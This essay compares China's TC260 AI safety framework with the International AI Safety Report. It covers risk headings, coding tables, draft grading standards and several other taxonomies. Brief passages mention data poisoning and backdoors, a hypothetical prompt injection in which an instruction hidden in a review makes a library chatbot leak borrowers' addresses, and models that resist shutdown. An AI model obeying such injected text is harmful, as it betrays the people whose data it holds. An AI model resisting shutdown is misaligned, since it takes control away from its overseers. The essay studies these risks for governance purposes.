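| Cyber attack and defence | Abuse for cyberattacks | 2026: cyberattacks |
| Espionage and leaks | Data leakage; leaks through improper use | 2025: privacy, in part |
| Technology monopoly and controls | Supply-chain security | None |
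| Strain on the governance of society | Explainability; bias; poisoning | 2025: bias |
| Changes in warfare | None | None |

Chen lists political security first and treats it as a problem of scale. According to a reprint of his list by the finance site JRJ, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026. He calls the effect "systemic" and attributes it to "hostile forces" that can now work cheaply and in bulk. Bengio and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for risks that need no hostile actor.

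Chen's fourth risk expands on the supply-chain item. He accuses "certain countries" of using entity lists (blacklists of foreign companies), technology controls, monopolies over industry standards and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* interprets this as criticism of the United States.

The fifth risk is that the law cannot keep up with AI. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify prejudice, and automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. TC260 lists several of these causes in version 1.0 of its framework, but not the legal lag. The subheading of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) is about that lag.

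Warfare is the main addition. Chen writes that AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing its use in intelligence, target recognition and decision-making in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. Lianhe Zaobao quotes him as writing that whoever senses, judges and strikes more precisely holds the initiative. He had made a related argument in April in the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi*, describing military AI as a front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

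In these passages, Chen warns that a rival may get ahead, but not that a machine may pick the wrong target. A Chinese heading on warfare modelled on his list would therefore still leave the case of the officer with five hundred targets largely unaddressed.

Chen's six headings also leave out jobs and AI that escapes human control, although TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle a year earlier. A security minister and a standards committee have different work to do. Business Standard describes Chen as seeing the risks mainly through political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, which fits his list much better than TC260's. Neither document alone represents "the Chinese view", because each omits something important in the other.

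### The 26 items counted

With the last two codes, the comparison of Framework 1.0 is complete.

| Group in Framework 1.0 | Equal | Contained | Overlapping | Unmatched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Data | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AI systems | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cyberspace | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Real world | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cognition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
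| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **All items** | **1** | **5** | **17** | **3** | **26** |

Three items in the Framework, on computing infrastructure, supply-chain security and leaks through improper use, have no match in the Report. Only the Framework's item on cyberattacks has the same scope as a section of the Report. Nine of the 26 codes are doubtful, including six for inherent risks.

Three items are unmatched on the most generous count, which accepts matches in boxes, in the chapter on risk management, and in either the 2025 or the 2026 edition. The number rises to seven if boxes and that chapter do not count. It also rises to seven if only the 2026 edition counts, because bias, unlawful data collection, flaws passed on by model reuse, and discrimination have matches only in the 2025 edition. With both restrictions, twelve items are unmatched, nearly half the list.

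A risk may appear in only one scheme because the other document's scope excludes it, because a publisher has a political reason to include or avoid it, or because the other document's categories leave no place for it.

| Gap | Missing from | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut-off | The Report | Political purpose |
| Ideological security | The Report | Political purpose |
| Computing infrastructure | The Report | Principle of division |
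| Leaks through careless use | The Report | Principle of division |
| Robots' hardware and sensors | The Report | Scope |
| Sexual images made without consent | Framework 1.0, as a named risk | Principle of division |
| Market concentration | Framework 1.0; the Report's 2026 edition | Scope, doubtful |
| Military use | Both | Scope |
| Concentration of political power | Both | Political purpose for TC260; scope for the Report, doubtful |

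The causes suggest which gaps could close. If Bengio and colleagues covered every kind of AI, most of the gap on robots would disappear. If TC260 listed harms instead of weaknesses, the classmate's picture would probably get its own item. Neither change would close the gaps on export controls or ideological security, where the disagreement is over whether the thing described is a harm.

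## Whether the choice of headings changes priorities

The argument that headings matter depends on headings influencing what people test, regulate and fund, and on the Framework and the Report having different headings. If both are true, an official who works from the Framework will attend to different risks from one who works from the Report, even where the two documents list much the same risks.

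The top-level headings differ, although by the most generous count 23 of the 26 items in Framework 1.0 have some match in the Report. It is harder to show that headings influence anyone. The better evidence comes from China, because TC260 has begun to turn the Framework into instructions for companies.

### From a heading to a test

In version 3.0, TC260 organizes its technical measures by the same three classes of risk, but it organizes the governance chapter by policy tool and the guidelines by stage of a system's life cycle. In the English text, the measures take up about four pages for inherent risks, five for application risks and three for derivative risks. The appendix on agents takes up about fourteen pages, more than the measures for all three classes together.

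In January 2026 the committee's secretariat published a draft guide to the security of AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Two state banks, the health commission's statistics centre and companies such as Huawei helped write it. The guide keeps the Framework's classes at the planning stage, where planners identify inherent, application and derivative risks and a note refers them to Framework 2.0. They then grade the whole application on five levels, based on the risks they found, the setting and the system's level of intelligence. Each organisation that builds or runs the system must have a security maturity level at least as high as that grade.

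Suppose a city wants AI to listen to emergency calls and rank them for ambulances. The planners could list misheard dialects as an inherent risk, dispatchers accepting a wrong ranking as an application risk, and dispatchers losing their jobs as a derivative risk. They would probably grade the application high, because lives depend on it. If they chose the fourth of the five grades, a supplier at maturity level three would have to improve or be replaced.

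At the testing stage, most of the class structure disappears. Testers first check qualities that the January guide groups under inherent security, such as reliability and fairness. After that, the tests depend on what the system does:

- If it generates content, they test for illegal, misleading or inaccurate output.
- If it controls a machine, they test for unplanned collisions, violent shaking and frequent stalling.
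- If it makes major decisions, they test whether people can explain the decisions, whether the decisions hold up when someone interferes with the input, and whether the model contains backdoors.

The ambulance system belongs to the last group. Its testers would probably discover the misheard dialects, but the tests would not show whether dispatchers accept wrong rankings or lose their jobs. This is partly unavoidable, because testing a program can't show whether it will cause unemployment. Still, the derivative heading makes planners aware of the risk without helping them address it.

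A risk can also lead to engineering measures when it is listed under a heading that doesn't suggest them. TC260 still classed loss of control as a derivative risk when it wrote the guide, but it told planners to provide for one-click human takeover, a return to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 similarly recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

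### The draft standard on grading

TC260 went further on 15 July 2026 with a draft national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. According to China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses in China, developers and operators would classify an application by its setting (such as finance or healthcare), task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and capability, then grade it by the probability and severity of the risks. China Briefing does not list scale of use, one of the Framework's three grading factors, among the attributes, but it could affect severity.

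An appendix to the draft lists risks in five domains, which China Briefing translates as cyber systems, information, the physical world, "cognition and derivative risks", and ethics. Four of these resemble the application groups in Framework 1.0. "Derivative" remains as part of one domain, but "inherent" is not a domain.

| Document | Part | How TC260 sorts | Are the three classes kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
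| Framework 3.0 | Technical measures | Inherent, application, derivative | Yes |
| Framework 3.0 | Guidelines | Stage of the system's life | No |
| Draft guide, January 2026 | Planning | Inherent, application, derivative | Yes |
| Draft guide, January 2026 | Testing | Inherent qualities, then what the system does | Partly |
| Draft standard, July 2026 | Classification | Setting, task, capability | No |
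| Draft standard, July 2026 | Appendix of risks | Five domains | Only traces |

The overall grade is the highest applicable level. If the ambulance system poses a low risk in four domains and a major risk in the physical world, its grade is "major", and it would be the same if the major risk fell under another heading. Omitting a risk from the appendix could make a large difference, because an assessor who works through the list may never consider it. This is a reason to worry more about omissions, such as the sexual images that Framework 1.0 does not name, than about which heading a risk falls under.

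Unlike classes, grades also affect companies' costs and sales. China Briefing expects companies to design products for a target grade, because changing a finished product would cost more. It also expects state-owned buyers to ask for conformity in tenders before any law requires it. A company might lower a product's grade by keeping a human in charge of the final decision, but it would gain nothing from persuading an assessor to class a risk as derivative instead of inherent.

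Some risks will be hard to grade under any heading because the draft standard requires a probability for them. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, notes that it is hard to calculate how likely AI is to replace jobs or to help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

The draft may still change. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and describes the comment period as unusually long. But 13 September 2026 is exactly sixty days after publication, so the year is probably an error and the consultation has probably closed.

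### Priorities that came before the headings

Even where a heading matches a priority, the priority may have come first, and AI agents are the clearest case. Three government bodies issued a policy on agents in May 2026, and China had also published a standard on agents' identities before version 3.0 came out, according to OhmyNews. TC260 gave agents their own heading in September. The new heading and its long appendix may well increase the attention agents get, but regulators were already working on the subject.

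The same holds for political content, over a longer period. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and privacy, discrimination and jobs supplementary. The Standard reports that Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI. Framework 1.0, which came a year later, has no heading for content and deals with it mainly in one item of the cyberspace group, so its headings do not show Beijing's most important priority.

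Listing a risk has not always led to regular testing for it either. TC260 has listed poisoned data and backdoors as inherent risks since 2024. In September, Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre, told CCTV that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and safety guardrails (央广网).

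The headings have had more success as vocabulary. The day after TC260 published version 3.0, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing took seriously the inherent and secondary risks of AI, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). But others do not always use the terms as TC260 does. CAICT also divides its chapter on technical and social problems into inherent and derivative, but it puts security holes in agents, misuse of open-source models and weaknesses in the software supply chain under derivative. TC260 would place these under application or inherent risks. In January, eight months before TC260 did, CAICT discussed models that resist shutdown as an inherent problem. For remedies, CAICT drops both headings and addresses developers, deployers and users separately.

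The effect on funding is the hardest to trace. Neither TC260 nor Bengio's team gives out money, so any effect would have to come through ministries, companies or research funders, which have their own plans.

### What the Report's classes are for

The Report recommends no specific policies, so it has no equivalent of TC260's path from framework to standard. A ministry or testing laboratory could adopt "malicious use" or "malfunctions" as a programme of work, but it would have to decide for itself which tests belong under each.

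Bengio and colleagues cut most of the systemic topics in 2026 but kept all three classes, which suggests that the Report's headings have little effect on its contents.

One of the Report's terms does appear in rules, but with another meaning. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have additional obligations. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, also has a policy on "systemic risks", by which it means dangers from powerful capabilities with both harmful and harmless uses. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, the policy has three levels:

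- Level 1: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights.
- Level 2: the model matches or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyse red lines, apply strict safeguards and get explicit approval. Before it publishes the weights, it must also test the model without its guardrails and consider a staged release.
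- Level 3: the model is at or beyond the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can demonstrate a sufficient margin of safety.

This scheme grades a model by how strong it is compared with its rivals, not by TC260's classes or grading factors. If another company releases a stronger open-weight model, a model at level 2 could fall to level 1 without becoming any safer. A Chinese developer can therefore set release priorities quite differently from the committee that writes China's standards.

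### Two earlier comparisons

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared the risks named in eight government policies with those in 16 policies from nine AI model developers. The researchers read the policies line by line, without using language models, and extracted every risk explicitly mentioned. They grouped similar risks into 314 detailed categories within a four-level hierarchy. The top level has four headings, which differ from both TC260's and the Report's: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

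Five of the eight government texts were Chinese, and together they covered 23 of the 45 third-level categories. The Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, covered 20 alone. The researchers found the Chinese rules more detailed than those of the EU or the United States. One category, "disrupting social order", appeared only in Chinese government texts, and the only company policies that covered it were those of the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Baidu. Months before it published the Framework, TC260 wrote one of the five texts, a set of basic security requirements for generative AI with an appendix of 31 risks, including the promotion of ethnic hatred. The January guide refers testers of generated content to a national standard that grew out of those requirements, so the most developed tests are based on an older list of risks than the Framework's.

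The best evidence that official lists influence companies is a comparison in *AIR 2024*. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the categories in the Interim Measures. For the two categories the policies missed, unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated industries, the companies relied on disclaimers that make users bear the risk. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI warned against uses that undermine workers' rights or increase surveillance of staff, but none of the company policies covered these uses. A likely explanation is that the Chinese measures bound the companies directly, while the order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Company policies also list what users may not do, so harm to workers may have seemed out of place there.

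If legal force makes the difference, the voluntary Framework should have less influence than the Interim Measures, whatever its headings. The comparison also covers only companies' written policies, and its researchers warn that including a harm in a policy does not show how much a company does to prevent it.

The study's counts are inconsistent. It reports seven categories common to China, the EU and the United States but lists ten, including privacy violations, discrimination and automated decision-making, and it gives the number of American categories as both 20 and 16. The researchers also left out companies' frameworks for the most dangerous capabilities, so the results are of little use for assessing loss of control or biological weapons, which matter most to Bengio and colleagues. The study describes the situation in mid-2024, before President Trump revoked the American order and before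 the Framework or a full edition of the Report existed.

A more current comparison is *The AI Risk Repository*, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They searched 17,288 records, added suggestions from experts, and ended up with 74 documents and 1,725 risks. Unlike the AIR researchers, they drew mainly on academic papers and reports. They sort each risk by cause and by domain. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy records the kind of harm, in seven areas such as misinformation, or privacy and security.

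Recording both cause and domain avoids a difficulty that TC260 and Bengio's team both face. Suppose a saboteur alters a company's training images so that its delivery robots ignore stop signs. TC260 calls this risk inherent, and the Report's classes have no settled place for it. The repository records the cause as human, intentional and before deployment, and the domain as privacy and security, so nobody has to choose between the two. However, about a fifth of the risks that the repository's team coded fell under "other" because the source did not make clear whether a human or an AI was the cause, or because both were.

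Slattery and colleagues also found that only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from several AI systems acting together. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework and the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues both cover them. On this subject the two documents are more like each other than like most of the published literature, despite their different headings.

Both projects count what texts contain, so they can show that headings differ while many of the items match. Neither measured which risks received more tests, inspectors or money.

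### Similar headings under another government

In July 2026, Taiwan's digital ministry issued a risk framework for other ministries, described in 聯合新聞網's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對*. It has three classes of risk: flaws in the technical design of AI systems, problems of operation and human interaction after deployment, and effects on social structure and the environment. These are very close to the inherent, application and derivative risks in China's framework, so comparing the two is close to an experiment on whether the choice of headings changes priorities.

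Several of the 20 items underneath, however, have nearly the same wording as subdomains in the MIT repository, such as overreliance and unsafe use, or the concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits. Neither TC260 nor Bengio's team gives the second of these a heading. Taiwan lists cognitive warfare, as TC260 does, although the two governments presumably have different attackers in mind. Taiwan's published list does not include ideological security. Ministries use the framework as a checklist to decide which uses of AI are high-risk, and may respond with anything from disclosure rules to a ban.

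If sorting risks by origin under three headings determined priorities, Taipei and Beijing should have arrived at more similar lists. Their politics seems to explain the differences better. One case cannot settle the question, especially since Taiwan's framework is three months old and may look different once ministries have applied it.

OhmyNews makes a broader version of the political argument, saying that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. It also says that American lawmakers regulate by how powerful a model is, South Korea by where people use AI, and China by what AI does. That oversimplifies China's approach, since TC260 also grades risks by setting and level of intelligence. The point about the state is stronger. Sheehan and Singer likewise end their reading of version 2.0 with the party's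 fears, including losing control of information and an AI that escapes human control, and therefore the party's control.

They also judge that the Framework is mainly for domestic use. TC260 publishes an official English translation, but it released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings the following week. They think China currently gives development more weight than risk, in both words and actions. A company that wants to know what Beijing will enforce would learn more from that emphasis than from the order of TC260's chapters.

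### Agreement on risks, disagreement on priorities

Brian Tse thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks but frame and prioritise them differently. This partly supports the argument that headings change priorities, but he does not claim that the framing causes the difference in priorities. Both the framing and the priorities could follow from the countries' situations. For example, Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, so Chinese regulators have more reason to worry about copies that nobody can recall.

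A meeting in London in April 2026 supports the claim about agreement. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Stuart Russell and other scientists signed a statement there on the common threat from AI cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Cyberattacks are also the only equal match between Framework 1.0 and the Report. But scientists who attend such meetings probably agree with one another more than their colleagues at home do, and Yao and Zhang are both senior advisers to the Report.

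In a notice of only a few lines, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, Liu and Yuan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai present the 2026 edition to Chinese readers as a matter of balancing risks and opportunities. They ask whether the world has become safer since the previous edition or faces a more complex situation, but they do not mention malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks. Such a short notice is slight evidence, but it fits the pattern in China Briefing and CAICT that people who summarise a risk document often keep its subject and replace its headings.

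A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that TC260 writes for people who fix or run systems, while Bengio and colleagues write for people who weigh evidence. Similarly, a hospital engineer and an epidemiologist would categorize the dangers of a new drug pump differently without disagreeing about any of them. The difference in audience does not explain the treatment of ideological security or export controls, where politics matters more.

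The evidence supports only a weak version of the claim that headings change priorities. Headings shape the forms planners fill in and the words officials use, but legal force, recent incidents and politics have more visible effects on what gets tested or regulated.

### What a mapping can be used for

A mapping helps most when two organisations want to exchange records. CAICT complains that Chinese companies hold data on vulnerabilities, cases and defences separately, with no shared platform and no common procedure for reporting and repairing faults. It cites the OECD's February 2025 framework for reporting AI incidents.

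Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in an online book review, and a library's chatbot reads the review and reveals borrowers' addresses. A Chinese laboratory following version 3.0 could file this under injection attacks, in the inherent class. A foreign institute that sorts by the Report's classes might search its records of malfunctions and miss it. With a mapping, both would know where to look. Better still, they could exchange the facts (who caused the incident, whether anyone intended it, when it happened and what harm followed) and each apply their own headings. The two taxonomies of Slattery and colleagues have fields for most of these facts.

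A mapping can identify which tests concern the same subject, but it cannot make their results comparable. CAICT reports that the language models it tested hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound in more than 30%. These figures belong under reliability, as does the 19% rate of potentially harmful medical answers that Bengio and colleagues cite, but comparing them with that rate would be meaningless. According to CAICT, even Chinese institutions struggle to compare their results with each other because they have not agreed on methods, datasets or measures.

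Companies that work in several countries can use a mapping to find gaps in their own risk registers. China Briefing says they may be able to reuse some of their preparation for the EU's AI Act, but warns them not to assume that its categories are equivalent to China's. Similarly, an "equal" code in this mapping means that two texts describe the same kind of harm. It does not show that a test that satisfies one authority will satisfy another.

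A mapping misleads when readers treat the number of unmatched items as a measure of how much either side cares. Matching categories by name is worse, because the same term can refer to different risks. DeepSeek's "systemic risks" are dangers such as a model that could help with an attack, while the systemic section of the 2026 Report covers jobs and human autonomy.
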